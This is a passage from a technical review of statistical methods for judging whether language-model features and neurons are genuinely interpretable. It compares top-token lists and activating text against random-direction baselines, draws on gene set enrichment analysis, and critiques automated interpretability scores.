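| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |
| WikiLM | 55.1% | 22.7% |

The real vectors had more than twice as many patterned tokens as the random ones, but the random ones also had many. The gap was wider for patterns of meaning, as opposed to grammar, with 24.9% for real vectors and 4% for random ones in GPT-2. In WikiLM, the random vectors had no patterns of meaning or grammar, only lists of names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary.

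The random baseline rests on only ten vectors per model, with about half a pattern each. That is roughly five patterns per model, so a different ten vectors could easily have given 10% or 25% instead of 16%. Geva and colleagues also applied the method to the complete output of a GPT-2 feed-forward layer, which is a weighted sum of its value vectors. Only 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a pattern other than common function words and punctuation, which is no better than the random vectors, even though the model uses these outputs.

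Researchers have made a similar comparison for singular vectors. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into a ranked list of directions, starting with the one along which the matrix stretches its input most. In 2022, researchers decomposed the attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2-medium and multiplied the resulting directions by the unembedding matrix. In the later layers, they judged 70–80% of the top 50 directions to be highly interpretable. They saw no meaningful structure when they put random Gaussian matrices through the same procedure.

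This is odd next to the 20% from GPT-2-large, because the singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix are isotropic random directions, so the two checks used the same null model. They used different models, but the standard of judgement probably matters more. When labelling real directions by hand, the researchers wanted 70–80% of the tokens to fit one theme, and few chance lists would manage that. A Gaussian matrix is also an easy opponent. A plain table of how often each word occurs in each document has interpretable singular vectors too, so a theme may only show that the weights reflect which words occur together. (With a random SAE on Gemma 2, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the effects of random features on the output were uninterpretable, even in late layers.)

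Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the unembedding matrix itself, and proposed a number for how coherent a list is. The Vocabulary Cluster Score is the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of the top *k* tokens:

VCS = 2 / ( *k*(*k* − 1) ) × Σ_{a<b} cos( **u**ₐ, **u**_b )

With *k* = 20 and the first 30 singular vectors of each model, the score averaged 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.39 for Gemma-2-2B. The highest score was 0.88, for a Gemma direction whose top tokens are English words spelled with the long s of old books, which looks like an f.

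Miyashita gives no scores for random directions or random sets of tokens, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. The score averages the same cosines that determine how strongly tokens rise together under an isotropic direction. At 0.88, the old spellings behave almost like a single token, so any direction that promotes one of them will probably promote the rest. Gemma's scores may also all be high because its rows share a large common component, which would raise the score of any 20 tokens. Its first singular value is 3.8 times its second, which suggests that it has such a component.

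The missing baseline matters most for the paper's safety claim. Miyashita reports that several of Qwen's singular vectors have top tokens too offensive to print, concludes that the training data left a trace in the weights, and recommends the method for auditing models before release. But these lists had scores below 0.20 and mixed unrelated subjects, as chance lists do. If one token in 200 in the vocabulary were offensive, thirty lists of 20 tokens chosen at random would contain about three offensive tokens. Finding the same tokens in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen adds little evidence, since its unembedding matrix started out as a copy of the base model's. The other two models had no such lists, which is some evidence that Qwen is different, though the difference could lie in its vocabulary. Counting offensive tokens in the lists of a few thousand random directions would largely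 settle whether Qwen's lists contain more of them than chance would produce.

### The shape of the whole histogram

Two standard statistics describe the shape of a feature's histogram of logit weights. With *s* for the standard deviation and *n* for the number of tokens,

skewness = (1/*n*) Σₜ ( (*w*ₜ − mean)/*s* )³

kurtosis = (1/*n*) Σₜ ( (*w*ₜ − mean)/*s* )⁴

Skewness is zero for a symmetric histogram and positive if the right tail is longer. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if the tails are heavier. Because kurtosis uses the fourth power of each token's distance from the mean, it is very sensitive to a few extreme tokens. Adding ten tokens at eight standard deviations above the mean to an otherwise normal histogram raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 3.7, but the skewness only from 0 to about 0.1.

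Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used these statistics to sort neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons promote a small set of tokens and leave the rest alone, which gives high kurtosis and positive skewness. One example promotes years between 1700 and 2050. Suppression neurons suppress a small set of tokens instead, which gives negative skewness. Partition neurons promote one large part of the vocabulary and suppress the rest, for instance separating tokens with a leading space from those without, which gives high variance.

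There is good evidence that high kurtosis in these neurons isn't chance. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2-medium trained from different random starts. The neurons that fired on the same text in all five tended to have higher kurtosis than other neurons in their layer. In each copy, prediction neurons also became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also used kurtosis to choose most of its case studies from OLMo-7B, taking the neuron with the highest value in each class. This is a sensible way to find clear examples, but they don't show what a typical neuron looks like.

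In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin applied the method to SAE features and found similar types. The features with the most extreme kurtosis promote closing brackets or quotation marks. Others have high skewness and promote digits, words in capitals or particular verb forms. Bloom and Lin did not set exact cutoffs, count the features of each type, or calculate what the statistics would be by chance.

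The textbook formulas for chance variation are unsuitable here because they assume independent normal draws. For 50,257 such draws, the standard error is √(6/*n*), or 0.011, for skewness and √(24/*n*), or 0.022, for kurtosis, so a kurtosis of 3.1 would be more than four standard errors above the expected 3. But in the example where a tenth of the tokens have double-length rows, every random direction has a kurtosis of about 4.4. A more reliable method is to calculate both statistics for several thousand random directions and compare the feature's values with theirs. Using cosines instead of raw weights, as Gurnee and colleagues did for their comparisons across layers, corrects for row lengths but not for related tokens. Unequal row lengths are less of a problem for skewness because they widen both tails equally.

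A component with an unremarkable histogram can still affect the model's predictions. In one copy of GPT-2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with unusually large weights but the smallest spread of logit weights in the model. It hardly favours any token over another, so no test on top tokens would pick it out, however well calibrated. Instead, it adds length to the internal state, and the final normalisation step then shrinks everything else, which makes the model less certain of its prediction.

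### How often real lists beat random ones

There seems to be no published figure for how often the top-token lists in a whole dashboard collection are more coherent than those of random directions. The closest result is from *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which tested whether the logit weights of features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B pick out a meaningful group of tokens. On average, 24% of features passed, but the rate rose from close to zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, so a single figure for a whole model hides most of the variation. Interpreting a pass rate also requires knowing how often random directions pass the same test. A rate of 24% would be far above chance if random directions passed 1% of the time, but only slightly above it if they passed 20% of the time, as in the informal estimate for GPT-2-large.

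Measuring this for the layer-8 SAE would be straightforward. One would compute the top ten tokens for all 24,576 features, for 10,000 isotropic directions and for 10,000 covariance-matched ones, then shuffle the lists together and have a judge score each for coherence without knowing where it came from. The score shouldn't use the unembedding matrix, as the Vocabulary Cluster Score does, because that matrix is what makes related tokens rise together in the first place. Variants such as "similarity" and "similarities" should count once. The cutoff would be the score that 5% of random directions exceed. If a share *f* of the real features exceed it, then the share that differ from random directions is at least

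( *f* − 0.05 ) / 0.95

so a result of 40% would mean that at least 37% of the features have lists that chance doesn't explain. The calculation would give one answer for each baseline, and the gap between the two would show how much of the apparent coherence comes from features simply lying where the model's activity is.

Computing the lists would take very little time, but judging them by hand would take a lot. Geva and colleagues report that their annotators needed 8.5 minutes per vector, which would come to about 3,500 hours for the real features alone. A language model could do the judging with far less human time, but its answers would need checking. When the researchers who studied singular vectors asked GPT-3 to name the theme of such lists, it tended to name one even where there was none, and they had to fill the prompt with mostly negative examples to reduce this. Mixing in the random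 lists would at least measure that tendency, since every theme the judge found in them would count towards the baseline.

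## Testing whether a feature promotes a set of tokens

Asking a judge whether ten tokens share a theme is slow, and judges differ in what they count as a theme. If a researcher can name the theme in advance, it is quicker to list every token in the vocabulary that fits it and test whether the feature promotes those tokens as a group. Biologists have tested groups of genes this way since the early 2000s, and Bloom and Lin borrowed the method in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*.

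### Gene set enrichment analysis

A typical experiment measures the activity of thousands of genes in two groups of samples, such as tumours that respond to a drug and tumours that don't. Often no single gene differs enough to survive a correction for multiple tests, even though a whole group of related genes has shifted slightly. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005), in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, set out a way to test the group as a unit:

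1. Rank all *N* genes by how strongly their activity correlates with the difference between the groups. Call the correlation of the gene at rank *j* *r*ⱼ.
2. Walk down the ranking with a running sum that rises at each gene in the set *S* and falls at every other gene. At rank *i* its value is

   Σ_{j ≤ i, j in S} |*r*ⱼ| / *R* − (genes outside *S* so far) / (*N* − *N*_S)

   where *R* is the total of |*r*ⱼ| over the set and *N*_S is the set's size. The enrichment score is the sum's furthest distance from zero, with its sign.
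3. Shuffle the group labels of the samples 1,000 times, and redo the ranking and the score each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores, among those with the same sign as the real one, that are at least as extreme.
4. To test many sets, divide each score by the average shuffled score for that set, which makes large and small sets comparable. The false discovery rate at any cutoff is then roughly the share of shuffled scores beyond it divided by the share of real scores beyond it.

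For example, a ranked list of ten genes might have three equally weighted set members, at ranks 1, 2 and 5. The running sum rises by 1/3 at each member and falls by 1/7 at each other gene. It reaches 0.67 after the second gene, falls to 0.38 after the fourth and peaks at the fifth, giving an enrichment score of 0.71. Subramanian and colleagues added the weights because an earlier version with equal steps gave high scores to sets clustered in the middle of the ranking. For one such set, weighting raised the p-value from 0.023 to 0.54.

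Using the whole ranking can reveal effects that a list of top genes misses. In muscle from people with diabetes, the genes for oxidative phosphorylation, which supplies cells with energy, were only about 20% less active on average. The enrichment score gave p = 0.008 for this set, while counting how many of its members were among the most changed genes gave p = 0.08. Subramanian and colleagues used a lenient cutoff, reporting sets with a false discovery rate of up to 25%. They did so because they wanted hypotheses to follow up, and their earlier family-wise correction had often yielded no significant sets.

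### The token version

Bloom and Lin used tokens in place of genes and logit weights in place of correlations. They applied the method to the layer-8 SAE of GPT-2 small, keeping only the 5,000 features with the most skewed histograms to make the plots manageable. Five of their sets came from spelling rules, including tokens in all capitals (2,775), tokens made of digits (1,691) and punctuation (529). Four came from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit that labels parts of speech: 2,007 past participles, 1,873 "-ing" forms, 413 base forms and 216 past-tense verbs. The last two were the 300 most common American boys' names and the 300 most common girls' names.

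Bloom and Lin computed no p-values for the 55,000 scores from these 11 sets, because they did not think that level of rigour suited such an early stage of the work. They skipped the false discovery rate because they were short of time, but said that anyone using the method at scale should add it. For the spelling and verb sets, they labelled the three highest-scoring features per set and did not propose a threshold. Their plots look like the Manhattan plots used in genetics, but the height of a point shows its enrichment score instead of its p-value, so a high point may still be due to chance.

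Several of the hits hold up on inspection. The top tokens of feature 89 suggest that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space. Its full histogram shows that it promotes all-capitals tokens more widely, and its activations on Neuronpedia fit this broader reading. Feature 5382 had the highest score, for "-ing" verbs. The tagger had wrongly put "Viking", "Ring" and "String" in that set, but the feature does not promote them, as it would if it tracked only spelling. Feature 18206 scored high for girls' names, and also promotes names outside the list of 300, such as "Nicole" and "Louise".

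Other hits had the wrong label. Feature 2896 scored high for boys' names and not for girls' names, but "gender" describes it better. The common boys' names are not its most promoted tokens, and it also promotes "Mr", suppresses words related to women, and often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". Feature 18006 scored high for both past participles and past-tense verbs, which is hard to avoid when most English verbs use one form for both. A researcher would have to compare pairs such as "began" and "begun" to separate them.

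Another problem is that GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. A feature that only records that the current token is a girl's name may have high logit weights on girls' names, whether or not the model uses it to predict one. Feature 18206 fires on girls' names, most strongly on the second half of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as "ole" in "Carole". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* gives evidence that sharing a matrix matters. Features with coherent top tokens are common in both the first and last layers of the Gemma-2 models, which also share one matrix, but become common only in later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has two separate matrices. A test for chance would not detect this problem, because the association between the feature and the names is real.

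### Four capitals in the top ten

Suppose that four of a feature's top ten tokens are in all capitals. Such tokens make up 5.5% of the vocabulary, so we would expect 0.55 of them in a random ten. If we shuffle the token labels, giving each token some other token's logit weight, the chance of four or more is

P(*X* ≥ 4) = Σ_{k=4}^{10} C(10, *k*) × 0.055^*k* × 0.945^(10−*k*) ≈ 0.0015

or 0.15%. For a single feature chosen beforehand, this is fairly good evidence. Among 5,000 features, about seven would do as well by chance.

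The importance of the seven expected false positives depends on how many features have at least four all-capitals tokens out of ten. If 70 do, about one in ten is a false positive, and the list is worth following up. If only ten do, most of them are probably due to chance. To make a claim about one particular feature found by searching all 5,000, a researcher needs a p-value of 1 in 100,000 or less under a Bonferroni correction, which requires at least six all-capitals tokens out of ten.

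This assumes that the tokens are independent. Suppose instead that all unembedding rows have the same length, that the rows of all-capitals tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with one another, and that all other pairs of rows are at right angles. A random direction would then put four or more all-capitals tokens in its top ten about 1.7% of the time, and the expected number of chance hits among 5,000 features would rise from seven to about 85.

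### Shuffling tokens or redrawing the direction

Geneticists have argued for two decades about a similar choice, whether to shuffle samples or genes. Shuffling samples, as Subramanian and colleagues did, preserves the correlations between genes. Shuffling genes needs fewer samples but treats related genes as independent. Subramanian and colleagues allowed gene shuffling for small experiments but warned that it may produce false positives.

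Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, advised strongly against shuffling genes. A small p-value from shuffling genes suggests that the same pattern would appear in new genes from the same patients, but a biologist wants to know about new patients. The p-value is also often far too small. In their simulations of 100-gene sets with no real effects, a test with a nominal error rate of 0.1% gave a false positive 4.9% of the time when the genes in a set had a correlation of 0.5.

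Much weaker correlations can do damage too. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, gave 100 genes a correlation of only 0.05, and four existing tests with a nominal error rate of 5% had actual rates of 37% to 42%. The reason is that the noise in related genes doesn't average out. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of a set's average as

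1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

for *m* genes with average correlation *ρ*. This is about 6 for the 100 genes. For the 2,775 all-capitals tokens, the same correlation of 0.05 would give 140, and a nominal 5% test would find an effect in about 87% of random directions. (The correlation that counts here is the excess over that between arbitrary tokens, because a direction that raises the whole vocabulary favours no set in particular.)

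Wu and Smyth object that shuffling samples changes the hypothesis. After the shuffle no gene differs between the groups, so a set can look significant because many genes differ, whether or not its own genes stand out. In *On testing the significance of sets of genes*, Efron and Tibshirani (2007) made 129 sets by picking genes at random from a breast cancer study. A test based on shuffled samples, with a false discovery rate of 10%, declared 113 of them enriched. The gene scores had a standard deviation of 1.43, against 1.01 after shuffling, so almost any set looked extreme. They propose standardising the set's score by the mean and spread of all the gene scores, separately in the real and the shuffled data, before comparing them. The choice of hypothesis has large effects in practice. In the benchmark *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, two methods frequently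 declared every set significant, and both test whether any gene in the set differs. Four methods that compare the set with other genes frequently declared none significant.

A dashboard has no samples to shuffle, but redrawing the decoder direction serves the same purpose. The closest precedent is from brain research. *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment* (Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito, 2021) examined studies that compare a map of some brain property, such as the density of one cell type, with maps of each gene's activity in the same regions. A gene's score is the correlation between its map and the property's map, much as a token's logit weight is the product of the decoder direction and the token's row. The usual test shuffles the genes. When Fulcher and colleagues applied it to 10,000 maps of random numbers, the average gene category in the mouse data was significant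 for 1.5% of them, compared with 0.002% when they also scrambled the gene data. For some categories the rate was above 20%. Those categories tended to contain genes with similar maps, and many concerned neurons or learning, so the false positives looked like sensible findings about the brain.

They then tested 14 real maps. Nine had significant categories when they shuffled the genes, one did when they compared the real map with random maps, and none did when the random maps were as smooth as real ones. Matching smoothness is the counterpart of using covariance-matched directions.

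Bloom and Lin noticed that some token sets scored higher than others across features in general, apparently for reasons other than size. The same mechanism may explain this, since sets of tokens with similar rows would score higher even on random directions. They also saw more features that favour girls' names than features that favour boys' names. This could be a bias the model learned, or the rows for girls' names could be more alike. Scoring a few thousand random directions on both sets would help tell which.

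Redrawing is also cheap. Let **ū**_S be the average unembedding row of the tokens in the set and **ū**_rest the average of the others. The difference between the average logit weights of the two groups is

*D* = ( **ū**_S − **ū**_rest ) · **d**

Dividing *D* by the lengths of both vectors gives a cosine, whose spread under isotropic directions is already known, so no simulation is needed. For one set and all 24,576 features, Bonferroni puts the threshold at a cosine of about 0.17. The enrichment score does need simulation, but it doesn't depend on the length of the direction, so one batch of random directions can serve every feature. The batch does need the same filter as the features. If a researcher tests only the most skewed fifth of the features, the fair comparison is with the most skewed fifth of the random directions. (Shuffling tokens avoids this problem because it leaves the histogram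 unchanged.)

Redrawing can also produce hits that mean little. Fulcher and colleagues found 149 significant categories for inhibitory cell density when they used random maps, but only eight when they shuffled genes. The density map followed a pattern that many genes share, so even a random group of genes correlated with it. The leading space could cause the same problem in GPT-2. A feature that promotes tokens beginning with a space would beat random directions on any set made up mostly of such tokens, even if they had nothing else in common. One can check for this by shuffling labels only among tokens that match in leading space and capitalisation. A set that beats both this restricted shuffle and the redrawn directions is much more convincing than one that beats either alone.

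Stricter tests miss some real effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied Wu and Smyth's correlation-adjusted test to seven data sets in which the ordinary test had found one true gene set and one false one. The adjusted test removed the false set in all seven but also missed the true set in two.

### Sets chosen after seeing the top tokens

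These tests all assume that the researcher chose the set without looking at the logit weights. If they chose the all-capitals set after seeing the top ten tokens, the p-value of 0.15% does not account for the other themes they might have noticed. If they could recognise 500 unrelated themes, each covering 5.5% of the vocabulary, about half of all random ten-token lists would contain four or more tokens from at least one theme.

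The correction is simple when the possible themes can be listed. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features in Gemma 2 2B that promote or suppress tokens beginning with a particular letter, and measures each by the share of its top 100 affected tokens that begin with that letter. The letter differs from feature to feature, so a fair null model would find the best of the 26 letters for each random direction and record that letter's share. For open-ended themes, the null model must include the step of naming a theme. Geva and colleagues did this by having their annotators label random vectors too.

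Another solution is to take the set from one source and test it on another. Subramanian and colleagues did this with two lung cancer studies, from Boston and Michigan. Only 12 genes were among the 100 most correlated with poor outcomes in both studies. Yet Boston's top 100 were strongly enriched in the whole Michigan ranking (p < 0.001), and the reverse test gave the same result. For tokens, one could take a feature's top 100 in one model and test them on the matching feature of a model trained from a different random start. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature promoted Arabic tokens in both of their models, so it would very likely pass.

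The text on which a feature fires is an easier source for the set of tokens to test. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) starts with features specific to one language and looks at their top ten tokens. It reports that features in deeper layers promote more coherent vocabulary from that language. Because the language is known before anyone reads the tokens, listing each language's tokens and scoring them as sets could turn this into a proper test.

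Bloom and Lin suggested two ways to build large libraries of token sets. One is to have a language model annotate the tokens that features promote, which is circular if the resulting sets are then used to test the same features. The other is to take sets from an SAE trained on the token embeddings. Such sets would probably contain tokens with similar rows, so a test that shuffles tokens would give many false positives for them.

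Multiple-testing corrections can handle a large number of tests. *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) checked 79,536 gene sets in the vocabulary of a biological model against known pathways. It applied Bonferroni within each set and the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure across all of them, and 13% of the sets passed. Bloom and Lin planned something similar for dashboards, with significant sets shown next to each feature's top tokens. Those corrections would only work if the p-values already allowed for the correlation between tokens.

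## Testing patterns in the text that activates a feature

A reader can draw a theme from the passages that activate a feature and test it on the feature's tokens, but the theme is easy to get wrong. The top twenty passages on a typical Neuronpedia dashboard are 0.08% of its 24,576 prompts, and they all come from the strongest activations.

### Why the top twenty passages can mislead

Looking only at a feature's top activations exaggerates weak preferences. Suppose each prompt's highest activation follows a normal distribution, and prompts from academic papers, which make up 5% of the text, average one standard deviation higher than the rest. Whether a prompt is academic then explains less than 5% of the variation in activation, yet academic prompts would fill about 11 of the top 20 places, and a reader would probably label the feature "academic writing". The academic share grows with more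 text. With 392,802 prompts, the number used for one newer Neuronpedia page, academic prompts would fill 14 or 15 of the 20 places.

A theme can also appear when the feature has no preference for it at all. If 5% of passages have the theme and the feature ignores it, we would expect one such passage in the top twenty, but some features will have several by luck:

| Passages with the theme, out of 20 | Probability for one feature | Expected number among 24,576 features |
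|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 1,900 |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 390 |
| 5 or more | 0.26% | 63 |
| 6 or more | 0.033% | 8 |
| 7 or more | 0.0034% | 0.8 |

These figures assume the theme was chosen in advance. A reader who could recognise 100 unrelated themes, each present in 5% of passages, would find at least one of them in four or more of the twenty passages about 80% of the time.

The table's figures are also correct only if the twenty passages are unrelated. A long document can supply several prompts, and if one activates a feature strongly, the others probably will too. If the passages came from ten documents, two from each, the chance of four or more sharing the theme would rise from 1.6% to 8.6%. With four from each of five documents, it would be 23%. In 2023, researchers who scored features of Pythia-70M, a small open model, took only one fragment from each document for this reason.

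Explanations of features are still often based on the examples that activate them most. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating explanations, ranks each feature's saved Neuronpedia examples by their highest activation and keeps up to 12 for annotation. It drops examples that differ only in spacing or capitalisation, but it can still keep different passages from the same document.

### The BERT illusion

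The classic demonstration of the problem used BERT, an older Google model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through it from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces at a special token standing for the whole sentence. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences that gave it the highest values.

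The top sentences for neuron 221 would have supported a different confident label in each of three datasets. On the Quora questions, the neuron seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

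To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
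| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Randomly chosen sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random sentences show that themes common in the text explain only a small part of the result. But the random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, so a clear theme in the top ten was no evidence that a neuron was special. The sample was small, though, and the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by up to about 20 percentage points in either direction.

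Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for the illusion. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so a direction that ranks one question about a song highly tends to rank others highly too. The same effect puts "similarity" and "similarities" together in token lists. The four collections also occupy different regions of BERT's space, so a single direction picks out a different cluster in each. Annotators added some patterns of their own, with the most generous finding 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest 0.56.

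The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others also accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Removing these outliers did not remove the illusion, but a passage that appears on many dashboards is still a poor guide to any one feature.

Some neurons did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections, where chance would give about one pair in 13 million. These relationships were real, but they appeared across the whole range of activations and would have been hard to see in ten extreme sentences.

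The 82% does not directly apply to SAE features. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most text, and training pushes it to respond to a narrower range of text. The closest tests on SAE features show a milder problem. EleutherAI, a research group, compared explanations written from the top examples with explanations written from examples across the whole activation range. For GPT-2 features, those from the top examples were narrower and predicted activations less well. Weak activations were also harder to explain, which fits what Bricken and colleagues saw with their Arabic feature.

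### Testing a theme on the rest of the text

The simplest protection against circularity is to name the theme from half of the documents and test it on the other half. The test should include passages from the feature's whole activation range and passages where it doesn't activate. Whoever judges whether a passage fits the theme shouldn't know how strongly the feature activates on it.

Suppose a researcher does this with the "academic writing" feature, using 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 silent ones. Academic writing again makes up 5% of the text. The judge finds it in nine of the ten most strongly active passages, in 12 of the 100 active passages overall, and in 5 of the 100 silent ones. Nine out of ten would almost never happen by chance, so the label does fit the top of the range. But it is wrong for 88% of the active passages. The label could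 still be useful if the strongest activations have most of the effect on the model's output, so it helps to report the share of total activation that falls on academic text as well as the share of active passages that are academic.

A researcher can also test the passages by blind labelling. They shuffle the sets of top twenty passages for each feature among sets of twenty random passages, then ask someone who doesn't know which sets are which to name a theme for each one or answer "none". The random sets show how often that person finds themes in ordinary text. In the BERT study, the top passages for random directions also showed themes more often than random passages did, so including them gives a harder comparison.

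Another check is to repeat the analysis on a different kind of text. Neuronpedia's pages for Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs use OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, while many of its Gemma pages use the Pile, which mixes web pages with papers, code and other sources. If a feature seems to be about medical research when analyzed on the Pile, it should also respond to medical research in web pages.

Sometimes a feature responds to a particular word that tends to occur in text on a theme, rather than to the theme itself. EleutherAI tests for this by putting a token that activates the feature among 19 random tokens from the vocabulary. If the feature still fires, the surrounding theme isn't necessary to activate it. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of features still fire in this test.

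A researcher can get a p-value for the theme by shuffling the theme labels, but has to move them in blocks because firings come in bursts. For the Llama feature with about 470 firings, suppose the theme covers 5% of the text and 40 firings fall within it, where we would expect 23.5. If the firings were independent, the chance of 40 or more would be about 0.09%. If they came in 94 bursts of five, each entirely inside or outside the theme, the chance would be about 10%. Shuffling the labels of whole documents keeps the bursts together, so here it would give a p-value close to 10%, even if the researcher didn't know how long the bursts were.

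### Scoring explanations automatically

Reading hundreds of passages for every feature is impractical, so researchers usually give the job to a language model. This scoring model sees the written explanation of a feature and makes predictions about text, and the auto-interpretability score measures how accurate the predictions are. The most common versions differ in what the model has to predict:

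| Score | What the scoring model predicts | Usual measure | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the feature is on each token | Correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Detection | Which passages activate the feature | Balanced accuracy or AUC | 50%, or 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Which passages have the right tokens marked | Balanced accuracy or AUC | 50%, or 0.5 |

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023. An unrelated explanation would get a correlation of zero on average, but an explanation can score well above zero without predicting which tokens activate the feature. Suppose half of the test passages are top examples, in which the feature has an activation of 10 on every other token, and the other half are random passages in which it is silent. An explanation that only identifies the top passages, and predicts the same activation for every token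 in them, has a correlation of 0.58. Researchers working on Pythia-70M encountered this problem. Some directions stayed active throughout passages full of numbers, and the explanation "numeric values" separated those passages from random ones but didn't identify which tokens were active. Scoring the top and random passages separately revealed the problem.

For detection, EleutherAI uses 50 active passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature is silent. A model that says "active" every time is right for 50 of the 70, or 71%, so plain accuracy would be misleading. Balanced accuracy avoids this:

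balanced accuracy = ½ × ( share of active passages called active + share of silent passages called silent )

A model that always predicts "active" now gets 50%. The same problem can arise when most examples are inactive. An evaluation on Neuronpedia scores each feature on a set of examples that includes ten random ones and two sampled by activation strength. On those twelve alone, a model that always predicts "inactive" would be right 83% of the time.

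Fuzzing uses only active passages, with some tokens marked. In EleutherAI's version, 50 passages have the active tokens marked and 20 have random other tokens marked. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses a prompt with five passages at a time and a warning that all, some or none of them may be marked correctly. Always answering "correct" would again be right 71% of the time in EleutherAI's version, and EleutherAI found that its scoring model almost completely failed to identify the wrongly marked passages.

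*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection and fuzzing scores as AUC, the probability that the scoring model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. When the model can only answer yes or no, as in that paper's detection prompt, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

Scores for single features are noisy. With 50 active and 20 silent passages, a model that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy between about 37% and 63% for 95% of features. Across 24,576 features, the highest score from random guessing would be around 75%. Averages over many features are much more reliable, but a researcher who sorts a whole SAE by score and picks from the top has to allow for high scores that arise by chance.

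A high score can also mean that the test was easy. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but few random passages contain "stop", so detection would rarely catch the mistake. Passages that activate features with similar decoder directions are harder controls. EleutherAI has also asked a model to write ten new passages that fit an explanation and then checked whether they activated the feature. For a significant fraction of explanations, they did not. Controls can also help when a model is writing the explanation. *Group-SAE* (2024) shows its explaining model ten active passages and ten random ones for each feature.

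*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline. Scores with the same name can also be computed differently. The paper's simulation prompt asks for one activation from 0 to 10 for each text, while the original method predicts one for every token. A difference between 0.7 in one paper and 0.6 in another is therefore weak evidence about which SAE is better. Comparing a score with the one a random explanation gets in the same pipeline is more useful, and EleutherAI reports that baseline alongside its results. Another baseline is the score of features from models with random weights.

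### When the text and the weights disagree

An explanation can describe the activating text accurately and still miss what the feature does. In *Beyond Activation Patterns*, Liu and Deng give the example of feature 11433 from layer 35 of Gemma-2-9B. The text that activates it seems to be about research statistics, and GPT-4o-mini explained it that way. But the feature's weights promote "among" as the next word. Liu and Deng call the explanation superficial because it misses this effect.

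The two descriptions may be compatible. Research papers often report a rate and then name the group "among" whom it was measured, so a feature that predicts "among" would often fire on statistical text. A good way to separate the two is to test whether the feature also fires just before "among" in sentences without statistics, such as "The game is popular among teenagers". If it does, the feature fires on statistical text mostly because "among" is common there.

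An SAE feature need not promote words related to the text that activates it, because its encoder weights can differ from its decoder direction. Liu and Deng found that the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B (about 0.55 in early layers) and considerably lower in Llama-3.1-8B.

EleutherAI describes a more extreme case in a small Pythia model. One feature fires on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but the tokens it promotes most are " her", " she", " herself" and other feminine pronouns. "Promotes feminine pronouns" looks like the right explanation, but it would score badly on detection because it doesn't describe the passages that activate the feature. A low auto-interpretability score can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the feature is easier to describe by its output.

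Liu and Deng do not measure how often the two kinds of explanation disagree. They find that about a quarter of features act directly on the output, but this doesn't mean the explanations disagree for the rest, most of which have no clear output theme to compare with the text. The one-quarter figure also depends on the cutoffs they chose for three tests: a feature's top tokens had to have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect had to be concentrated on few tokens. They set each cutoff at the median for one layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features passed each test by construction. They note that other cutoffs would change the percentage but not the overall pattern across layers.

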